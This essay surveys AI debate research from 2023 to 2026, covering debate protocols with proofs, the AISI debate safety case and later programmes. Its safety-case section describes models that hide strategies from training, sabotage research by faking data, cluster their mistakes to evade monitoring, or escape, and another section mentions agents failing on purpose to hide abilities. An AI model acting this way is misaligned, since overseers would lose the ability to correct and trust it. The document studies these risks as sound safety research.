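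Hidden text also arguably resembles part of the real problem. Experts often know more because they have read more, and useful debates will probably need evidence that a judge can check. Bowman suggested links to scientific papers, or code that the judge could run. Radhakrishnan thought that a gap in ability was closer to the situation people would eventually face, but that hidden-text debates might work similarly and would be easier to start with.

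It makes practical sense to begin with hidden text, because if debate could not help a judge who lacked only the story, there would be little reason to try it on harder problems. But Kenton and colleagues' results are evidence against assuming that success will carry over, since most of debate's advantage over the judge alone disappeared once everyone saw the same material. They did not train their judges to weigh debates, so the problem may be those judges rather than debate itself. In the October 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael mentioned more encouraging early results on MMLU from Charlie George of the AI company Elicit, but said much more evidence was needed.

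Michael also pointed out that the experiments had measured whether debate made the supervisor more accurate. The larger aim is to train a model to answer more accurately itself. Michael expected this to need many human judges and as much investment as companies had already put into RLHF. Google DeepMind tested such training on mathematics problems in 2026.

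## Debate protocols with proofs, 2023–2026

An experiment can show whether one judge did better with one pair of debaters, but not whether the rules of debate favour honesty in general. The 2018 proof was an attempt to show that they do, but only for debaters with unlimited computation. Obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither debater can find, showed how heavily the proof relied on that assumption.

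From 2023, theorists at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities designed new debate protocols and proved what those protocols guarantee. In each protocol, one debater, Alice, defends an answer and the other, Bob, looks for a reason to reject it.

| Protocol | What the debaters do | What the judge does | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Alice writes out every step and Bob names a faulty one | Checks that step | An argument short enough to write out in full |
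| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, Bob gives each a probability, and Alice picks one to pursue | Rules on the last sub-claim | A conclusion that survives small errors in its sub-claims |
| Debate with few queries (February 2026) | Alice writes out a computation and Bob names a faulty part | Reads as few bits as possible | For the hardest problems, debaters with unlimited computation |
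| Fractional block sensitivity debate (October 2026) | Alice splits her claim, and Bob either shows that it is too fragile or picks a sub-claim at random | Rules on the last sub-claim | The same kind of robust conclusion as in prover-estimator debate |

### Doubly-efficient debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, then all at Google DeepMind, published *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* in November 2023. One of their examples was a model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but having experts read a whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive. The researchers wanted a judge to have to read only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

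Complexity theorists already knew how to check a long computation done by a single untrusted machine. Their methods require an exact definition of the computation, and nobody can write one for a person's judgement that a clause is fair. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore treated human judgement as a *black box*, which the debaters and the judge can query but not look inside. The main theorems about a single machine no longer hold when the computation includes a black box, but adding a second, competing machine makes it possible again to check the computation efficiently.

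The simplest version works like this:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer, including each human judgement it relies on.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person if it involves a human judgement.
4. Alice wins if the step is right.

Obfuscation fails here because Alice has to write out every step. If her final answer is wrong, some step does not follow from the ones before it, and Bob can find it by redoing the computation in order. This takes Bob about as long as it took Alice.

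Suppose the computation has *T* steps and each question to a person is at most *l* bits long. According to the theorem, the honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* steps of computation and the judge roughly *l* log *T*. For a million steps, log *T* is about 20. The number of human judgements does not depend on *T*. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computation.

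#### When people disagree

People often answer the same question differently, so another theorem models each human judgement as the answer of a person picked at random. At each such step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters draw the answer together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The answer is yes if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. Independent copies of the debaters choose the numbers, so neither side can steer the draw. This solves the problem with random steps that the 2018 proposal had left open.

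In one example from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and gives a 75% probability that a person would see a clear flaw in it. Bob can stop the debate at this or any other step to dispute her probability. If he does, the judge asks a number of people whether they see the flaw, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 75%.

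Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires a limit on their effect. If no human answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than *K*δ, for some number *K*. An average of many people's answers meets this requirement because small errors in each person's probability barely move it, but checking whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because one changed answer reverses the result.

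Under these rules the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result would raise this to about 98%. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with *T*. Even with *K* = 1, the published rules require about 20 million human answers to settle one objection, though a version that the theorists checked by computer uses different constants. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the number of judgements grows, but not for estimating how many a real debate would need.

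#### What the theorems exclude

Alice may have to find the solution herself, such as a research plan and a justification for it. The theorems still apply if people could check the whole justification given enough time. This covers the classes NP and MA with human judgement added, which is about the limit of what Barnes and Christiano had thought debaters with limited computation could handle. Debate reduces the judging work because people settle one disputed step instead of reading every step.

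The theorems apply only to problems whose answers people could check with a written argument of feasible length. They also require debaters who can accurately predict what people would say at every step, because Alice writes out the human judgements without asking anyone.

### Prover-estimator debate

Writing everything out gives up much of what made the 2018 game attractive. A model that wrote a program would have to document how every piece works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance, whereas in the 2018 game it would have to explain only what its opponent challenged. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) tried to restore that advantage without letting obfuscated arguments win. Irving had moved to AISI by then.

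Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob no longer has to find an error, only to say how likely each sub-claim is. One round goes like this:

1. The round begins with a claim and the probability that Bob has already given it.
2. Alice says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims that would settle it.
4. Bob gives each sub-claim a probability, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
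5. The protocol uses Bob's probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each sub-claim, and works out whether the main claim would then be true.
6. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, Bob gains and Alice loses.
7. Alice picks a sub-claim to be the next round's claim.

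In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the debaters score Bob's probability against that decision. Alice also receives a small reward at the start that increases with the probability Bob gives to her answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims that all have to be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. In the 2018 game, Bob would have to guess which. Here he can give the main claim 0% and each sub-claim 90%, which is consistent if he says that exactly one of the ten is false. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim and say whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

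Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob has such a reply to any dishonest strategy. The proof starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice has a test that can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no useful test is left, and Alice can hardly do better than chance at predicting Bob's errors.

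The resulting strategy needs more computation than Alice's. The computation grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per claim, so it is not vastly more as long as each claim has only a few. Nobody could carry out the procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would have to find one by other means.

#### Stability

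A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose the claim and all ten sub-claims are true. Bob can give the claim 0% and each sub-claim 90%, which puts him 100 points off on the claim but only 10 points off on each sub-claim. If the sub-claim that Alice picks also has ten necessary parts, he can be just 1 point off on each of those.

*Stability* limits how much Bob can change the conclusion by making small errors in many sub-claims. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the sub-claims' probabilities can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. The ten-part argument has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that the conclusion needs only a majority of nine pieces of evidence, and all nine hold up. Then ρ is 1.8, and Bob would have to be off by at least 56 percentage points on one of them to deny the conclusion.

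The scoring compensates for any remaining shrinkage in the error by weighting each round ρ times as heavily as the one before. With ρ = 4, Bob can cut his error to a quarter in each round, but the penalty per point of error is then four times as large. By the end, a lie about the original answer has made him lose at least four times what he gained from it.

With *d* rounds after the initial answer, an honest Alice can get an average reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. If she answers only a fraction of the questions correctly, Bob can use a suitable strategy to limit her average reward to little more than that fraction of 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Alice therefore gets a higher reward for being honest, but the reward is small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, it is 1/256 for a correct answer. Developers could also tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

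To collect this reward, Alice needs a stable argument and must know the answers to her own sub-claims. Otherwise she may lose while telling the truth, which makes the protocol less useful but no less safe, since a dishonest Alice still gains nothing.

One way for Alice to obtain stability is to support each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and let a majority decide. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, so ten studies that share the same faulty data could all be wrong together.

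Most mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that debaters could submit computer-checked proofs of mathematical sub-claims and use debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

The main theorem in the 2025 preprint contained an error in how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and a corrected version by all six authors appeared in July 2026.

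#### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the protocol for other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, responded that she was impressed by the mathematics but did not consider it a "substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up hard questions. She also found the paper's title "a bit misleading".

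Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at AISI, asked why. Pfau expected most people who knew about obfuscated arguments to change their minds, because the new work showed that such arguments threaten only an honest debater's ability to win. Barnes replied that this had always been the problem. A judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look just like them, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

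Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment. He said AISI hoped to see more experiments with people and to build datasets that would reveal obfuscation, since later experiments had been too weak to detect it. Barnes wanted those experiments to use well-trained judges and to aim for very reliable answers instead of a statistically significant lead over a baseline. Brown-Cohen and Irving had written that the paper did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

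Barnes's objection seems right about long chains of reasoning in which every link matters, because an honest debater who relies on one can still lose. The corrected definition of stability allows errors to grow somewhat from one level to the next, but a long chain would have a very high ρ. Still, the protocol does better than ignoring every suspicious argument, because an honest Alice can win with sub-claims that Bob cannot check, as long as enough evidence supports her conclusion. Barnes thought honest debaters in the physics trials might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

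Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both can draw on the same knowledge and rules of thumb, as two copies of one model would. The guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model.

### How little the judge has to read

Human time is one of the main resources debate requires. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate a judge can read and still decide correctly. They defined a problem's *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits the judge has to read from the question and the debate combined. Brown-Cohen and Irving's co-authors included Simon Marshall of AISI and the complexity theorists Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers University.

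Their basic result concerns circuits, which are networks of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit with *s* gates outputs 0, and Bob claims that it outputs 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's own values end in 1, he names the final gate.
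3. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ *s* bits.
4. The judge reads the gate's value and its two inputs, which takes three more bits.
5. Bob wins if the values break the gate's rule, or if the final gate has the value 1.

If Bob names an AND gate for which Alice has written inputs of 1 and 0 but an output of 1, Bob wins. The judge has read log₂ *s* + 3 bits, where *s* is the number of gates in the circuit. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and doubling the size of the circuit adds one more. The protocol works because a wrong final value must come from at least one wrong gate.

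In their main theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that PSPACE/poly contains exactly the problems that a judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by giving the computer a polynomially long list of hints that can depend only on the question's length.

One half of the proof applies the circuit method to the judge. In the 2018 game, the judge's decision is a polynomial-time computation, so a polynomial-size circuit can carry it out. After the debate, Alice writes out that circuit's values and Bob names a faulty gate. If the question has *n* = 1 million bits and the circuit has *n*² gates, the judge reads about 43 bits.

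The other half starts from a judge who reads only *a* log₂ *n* bits. There are fewer than *n*ᵃ places the judge could ever look, whatever those bits turn out to be. The debate therefore needs only a polynomial number of moves, and a table of where to look next can serve as the hints.

According to the paper's conclusion, the judge needs to read about 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That is roughly the minimum when every bit of the question matters, but the theorem allows harder problems to need several times as many. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read does not help much, since some problems still require at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

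The 23 bits the judge reads can't be counted as 23 human judgements, because checking a gate requires no opinion about whether, for example, a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how many questions about human values such a debate would need. Debaters can play the circuit game if they can evaluate the circuit, but to reach PSPACE the theorem again assumes that they have unlimited computation. The result reduces the judge's work but doesn't make obfuscated arguments any easier to refute.

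### Picking sub-claims at random

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, returned to debaters with limited computation. Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun were at the University of Texas at Austin and Lijie Chen was at the University of California, Berkeley. Brown-Cohen was the fourth author, and Irving was not involved as an author. Their protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate, with simpler rules:

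1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed on a rule for combining them, such as a majority vote, and Alice loses if her answers do not imply her claim.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. Alice loses if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, ρ.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend it in the next round.
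5. After *d* rounds, the judge checks the one claim that remains.

Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which papers are sound, and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim.

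Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One false claim among the 50 would overturn the majority, so Bob's chance of finding it falls to 1 in 50. If the agreed limit is 4, he does not have to look for it. Alice loses because her argument is too fragile, even if all 50 papers are sound.

#### How to measure fragility

Li and colleagues measured this fragility with *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs. A group of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in the group would change the conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight, and the weights in every sensitive group must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights, and it equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

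When 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, every sensitive group contains at least 17 of those 66, so it is enough to give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The weights then sum to 66/17, or about 3.9. When a conclusion needs all *n* of its sub-claims, each sub-claim is a sensitive group by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sum is *n*.

Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive group. The group's weight is at least 1 and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob picks one of her false answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

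Bob's chance of catching a false answer over *d* rounds is at least 1 in ρ^*d*. With three rounds and ρ = 4, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch a false answer with 95% probability. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, checking all the claims at the bottom of the three-level tree would take 99³, or 970,299, checks.

In the theory, an honest Alice never loses, however often the debate is repeated, provided the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. A practical version would need to tolerate occasional losses.

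#### A guarantee that does not depend on the opponent

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a strategy that can keep Alice's reward low for each dishonest strategy she might use, but he may need a different one each time. Similarly, if one player in rock-paper-scissors has to announce a move first, the other always has a winning reply, but no single move wins every time. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy and the other gives the best response. To train models towards such an equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

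In the new protocol, Bob can use the same random method against every Alice, and an honest Alice with a suitable argument beats every Bob. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Their guarantee also holds for each question separately. Under the prover-estimator guarantee, which holds only on average, a model could remain wrong on a small share of questions.

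#### Why human judgement sets a limit

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. They imagined an honest Bob and the judge working together, able to see the whole tree of sub-claims and put *m* questions to human judgement. However the pair choose their questions, there is a set of human answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed, and they have at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of looking at it. To be right at least 95% of the time, they need at least 0.9ρ^*d* questions, or 58 when ρ^*d* is 64. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different.

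The limit arises because the only way to learn anything about a human answer is to ask for it. If answers to different questions followed a known pattern, one answer could reveal something about others. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) showed that their judge needs only one query to the black box if its answers follow a suitable kind of polynomial. A database can be put in that form, but there is no known way to do the same for human judgement. Li and colleagues thought it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind a person's judgement, though a weaker assumption about its structure might be enough. They also suggested using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol leaves unused.

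### Does debate need two AI systems?

Chen, Kalai and Xi, all at MIT, wanted to do without the second debater. They objected that debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them must tell the truth. In their alternative, a single AI convinces the judge that it has carried out a computation correctly. This works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, because the judge can then check a sample of them. They considered this condition natural, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn means little.

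Li and colleagues pointed out that this condition is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity when an argument has a single step. The argument must therefore still be robust without Bob. Removing him also has the drawback that everyone has to fix the whole computation in advance, while debaters can split up a claim as they go.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also objects that debate assumes one truthful AI, even though oversight matters most when people do not know whether they can trust any of the AIs. This is a serious problem if someone just asks two untrusted models to debate, but less serious in training, because the proofs do not require anyone to know which debater is honest. They show that honest play wins, so the rewards should push both models towards honesty.

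That defence relies on training to find the winning strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that existing theory ignores this step, because a winning strategy can exist without training being able to find it. Prover-estimator debate is especially vulnerable to this objection, since its proof builds Bob's strategy from answers that no real training run would have. In the newer protocol, Bob's strategy is an explicit calculation, so training has less to find, but Alice still has to learn to find robust arguments. Researchers have since trained models with prover-estimator debate to see what the models learn in practice.

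A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the person who reads it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can make each statement accurate without controlling what else the transcript conveys, and that framing can change how people interpret true evidence. The proofs model the judge as someone who answers a question the same way, or with the same probabilities, regardless of how a debater words the case around it.

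## Irving's programme at the UK AI Security Institute and after, 2024–2026

After Geoffrey Irving joined AISI in 2024, he and three colleagues tried to list everything a developer would have to demonstrate to show that a particular model is safe to use. A proof that honesty wins in debate is not enough, because training may never find the honest strategy and the judges may share a blind spot, which the proof rules out by assumption.

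### From Google DeepMind to the UK government

At Google DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team and co-wrote the first doubly-efficient debate protocols. He decided to join AISI in December 2023 and started in April 2024. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that too few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He was also uneasy about safety work at AI companies because it speeds up AI as well as making it safer, even though he thought the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases.

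In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote as he prepared to leave in 2026, Irving recalled thinking of the job as giving up technical safety research for policy advice. He did not take it to work on debate. He had believed that most of the research he cared about belonged in companies, which have the best access to new models. He now calls that "a bad take", because company safety teams explore only a narrow range of methods and leave much for others to try. At first, about 80% of his technical advising was on safety cases. By the end, about 20% was on alignment, and the rest went to AISI's other research teams.

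### A safety case built on debate

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why a system is safe to use in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. In 2025, UK AISI published a sketch of a safety case for a model trained by debate, written by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving.

They imagined an AI company using a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. One copy of the model advises the developers but cannot run code. Another works in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, get back something like a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks, and then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

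To show that the agent in the datacentre is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could score much better by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

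#### Has training found the best strategies?

Developers can see when training stops improving a model. That suggests a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either debater, but a very different strategy might still do much better. Buhl and colleagues had only weak evidence that training could find the global equilibrium. Efficient methods exist for games in which every situation can be listed in a table, but that isn't possible for a debate in ordinary language. A model that knows something from long experience might also need an enormous argument to justify it step by step, which would make good play harder to learn.

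Their greatest concern was *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, both debaters might know a good objection to a flawed experiment but never raise it, so that people don't find out about it. The rewards would then level off just as they do when the debaters have run out of better moves.

The developer therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. Nobody yet knows how to get a reliable one. One suggestion is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob has probably found no strong replies that the earlier training missed. But if Bob is avoiding the same replies as Alice, this test will miss them. Another suggestion is to have a trusted model write many answers and pick the best, which gives a minimum for how much the model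 in training should be able to improve. Buhl and colleagues expected that developers would also need new ways of looking inside the model.

The researchers preferred working on exploration hacking to detecting *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developers, because scheming is hard to define. An exploration guarantee only has to show that the model is really trying to maximise its reward. That helps only if truthful answers earn more reward, since a model that explores thoroughly under a bad reward will get better at the wrong thing. The sketch includes no evidence that exploration hacking is the main obstacle, which the researchers called "mostly a hunch".

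#### Does winning mean being right?

Since nobody can check most of the agent's answers directly, the researchers compared debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that would write out every possible argument and reply and ask a simulated human judge about every path through them. M would take far too much computation to run. The safety case holds only if debate gives almost the same answers as M, and M is right about most questions even when small errors occur.

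Obfuscated arguments threaten the match between debate and M, because M would find the hidden flaw by checking everything. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to prevent this. The corrected proof of July 2026 supplies part of what they needed, but only for stable arguments. They had no evidence that the relevant questions have stable arguments, though they expected the protocol to return no answer rather than a wrong one when an argument was unstable.

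M could also be wrong. An experienced researcher may correctly judge that a project will fail but be unable to prove it from smaller claims, so M might reject that judgement. A debater might also change the meaning of a word between sub-claims, and judges who see only the final sub-claims would not notice. Prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination, which guards against this trick.

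Human error matters most when judges all make the same mistake, such as finding one kind of bad statistical argument convincing, because the model can learn to exploit it. The researchers suggested trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but acknowledged judges might do worse in other fields. A model would also stand in for the human judges during training, and it might misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The researchers expected good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure, and Irving has since worked on systematic human error.

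#### How many mistakes are too many?

A model that was honest in training might behave differently in use, so in the sketch, debate continues after deployment. Debaters argue over every answer and action, and developers retrain the model at regular intervals.

The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which a separately trained version of the model debates it several times and the developers use it only if it passes every time. A false paper with a 20% chance of passing each debate would pass five independent debates only about 0.03% of the time. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all five about 77% of the time. But if the judge had a blind spot, the debates would not be independent, and a paper that exploited it could pass all five.

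Buhl and colleagues also gave a formula for the total harm. Suppose no single decision can do more than *D* of damage, and developers retrain after every *k* decisions. Over *T* decisions, the loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is at most a fixed multiple of

*Dk*√*T* + *Dε′T*.

The first term is the loss from mistakes made before retraining corrects them, and the second is the loss from mistakes that debate never catches. Making four times as many decisions doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so in a long deployment the uncaught mistakes matter most.

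The last step is to estimate how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage a piece of research. The researchers cautiously assumed that every mistake would be as harmful as possible. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run would be less than one in a million. However, a scheming agent could make no mistakes in two runs and 30 in the third, and still average 1%. The developer therefore has to show not only that the average error rate is low, but also that the agent cannot concentrate its mistakes in one run or spread a coordinated plan over several. Resetting the datacentre makes coordination between runs harder, but copies of the same model might still make matching choices without communicating.

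None of this works in a high-stakes setting, where one bad action could be disastrous, because retraining would come too late. The researchers hoped developers could still use early superhuman systems under these restrictions to do alignment research for later ones.

They concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI researchers more broadly for borrowing the term "safety case" without following the practice behind it. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers tend to use one to justify a system they have already built. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to a case based only on testing a finished model, because the sketch specifies how to train the model and how to keep correcting it in use. But the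 sketch's account of hazards is thin, since it works through research sabotage and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre for later.

### The Alignment Project

The sketch became the basis for the alignment section of AISI's research agenda, so debate was central to the institute's own plans in 2025. That July, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund with a much wider purpose than debate. The fund now describes itself as worth over £27 million and offers up to £1 million per project, sometimes more. It made 60 grants in its first round.

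The project's backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agencies UKRI and ARIA. Two of its expert advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, support it because it seeks provable guarantees. Theoretical work on debate has the same aim, but other methods could also offer such guarantees. In its public description, the project seeks help from cognitive science, learning theory and information theory. The description does not mention debate or how much of the money goes to it, so the size of the fund does not measure support for debate.

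One grant went to three economists whose work is far from debate but addresses a similar problem. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) studied how to reward AI agents when nobody knows what the agents want or what they can do. Their theory uses the fact that an agent can hide an ability, for example by failing at a problem on purpose, but cannot fake one. They worked out which behaviour a system of rewards can bring about under this condition. Their examples include agents that score one another and agents that compete because their rewards are linked. Debate also links the rewards of two agents, but it adds an exchange of arguments and a judge.

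### Resolution

Irving left AISI in 2026 for family reasons and moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area. In June he and others launched a nonprofit called Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team, including Pfau, and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks change during training. They wanted to raise an initial $100–150 million and have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

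Debate has a smaller place at Resolution than it had in the safety case. The launch post names five areas of interest: scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory, mathematical explanations of what models know, and the "personas" that models take on. It lists debate under scalable oversight, alongside amplification and "scientist AI", a proposal to build AI that explains the world instead of acting in it. The founders did not think any single approach was very likely to succeed, and hoped partial successes in different areas could be combined.

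They warned that debate would be "useless if game-theoretic equilibria are safe but cannot be reached by practical training". This problem was also the biggest gap in the safety case. Resolution hopes that learning theory can predict which equilibria training will reach. The founders do not expect to prove this for real neural networks. They plan to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

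Irving described the state of debate in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The host, Tom Reed, who had worked with him at AISI, dates the recording to 29 June 2026. Irving had co-written a protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments, but when asked about them he replied, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." His view was close to that of Beth Barnes, who had doubted that the protocol solved the original examples. Irving thought any method in which models supervise models could run into the same difficulty once people can no longer check the results.

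He also doubted that current experiments could reveal the problem. People can argue for hours and make hundreds of points, but he said that models lost accuracy after a few turns. Debates this short cannot show what happens when a superhuman debater builds a very long argument. Resolution therefore wants to study simplified mathematical models of superhuman debaters and run small experiments designed to bring out specific problems early.

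This approach reflects a disagreement between two of the people who proposed debate, Irving and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. According to Irving, they were already arguing about it at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on enough good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving expected a sharp change once models surpassed people, because all the training data would come from before that point. His distrust came partly from Sparrow, a DeepMind model trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. One model from about 2022 is weak evidence about much stronger ones, and Irving agreed that better models probably generalise better, but he did not want to rely on that.

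### Yudkowsky and Irving on scalable oversight

In August 2026, Irving debated these questions at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), the 90-minute debate covered the difficulty of aligning superintelligence and how Resolution might help, and then scalable oversight in depth. The two took turns stating beliefs, and each raised or lowered a hand to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky began by saying he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions, or any close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

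Even so, several things Irving had told 80,000 Hours in June support Yudkowsky's conclusion. One is that developers can learn from failures of capability much more safely than from failures of alignment. While training its Go program AlphaGo, DeepMind sometimes produced a version that looked superhuman against copies of itself but lost badly to a person. The team noticed, changed something and tried again. Irving asked listeners to imagine that oversight fails equally often on capability and alignment, say 20% of the time. A capability failure produces a weak model and delays the developer, whereas an alignment failure produces a model that takes over, leaving no chance to try again.

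Irving also accepted that the task may require too much precision. He said that if a superintelligence is safe only when its goals match a very exact target, "we're not going to make it".

Irving hoped that training might correct its own errors. A model that starts out close enough to good behaviour could help supervise its successor well, and that successor could do the same for the next, so small mistakes would shrink with each generation instead of growing. Whether this happens depends partly on the method of oversight, and he thought researchers had tried too few methods to give up.

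Irving drew his argument for including an opponent from American politics. Robert Moses, a powerful New York official, drafted state laws with clauses that gave him more power, and legislators noticed them only after voting. Irving pointed out that a second Moses, working against the first, would have read the bill and warned everybody. The example supports debate when the opponent can find the clause. An obfuscated argument is more like a bill so complicated that even the second Moses cannot find the clause, in which case having an opponent does not protect anyone.

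Irving was more hopeful about institutions than Yudkowsky, but not confident. He thought AI development should already have slowed down, and that agreement among fewer than ten company and government leaders might be enough to slow it. A pause of a few months could let developers use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower, and that they would be unlikely to choose in a race. He was unsure whether the political will existed.

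Irving proposed an experiment on whether training corrects its own errors. Researchers would train a small model many times, save perhaps 1,000 versions along the way, and map the points where training could turn towards good or bad behaviour. They could then test which methods of oversight steer it towards good behaviour. The results might show where developers need to take the most care, though he did not think experiments on a small model could settle what a superintelligence would do.

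## What helps and misleads judges, 2025–2026

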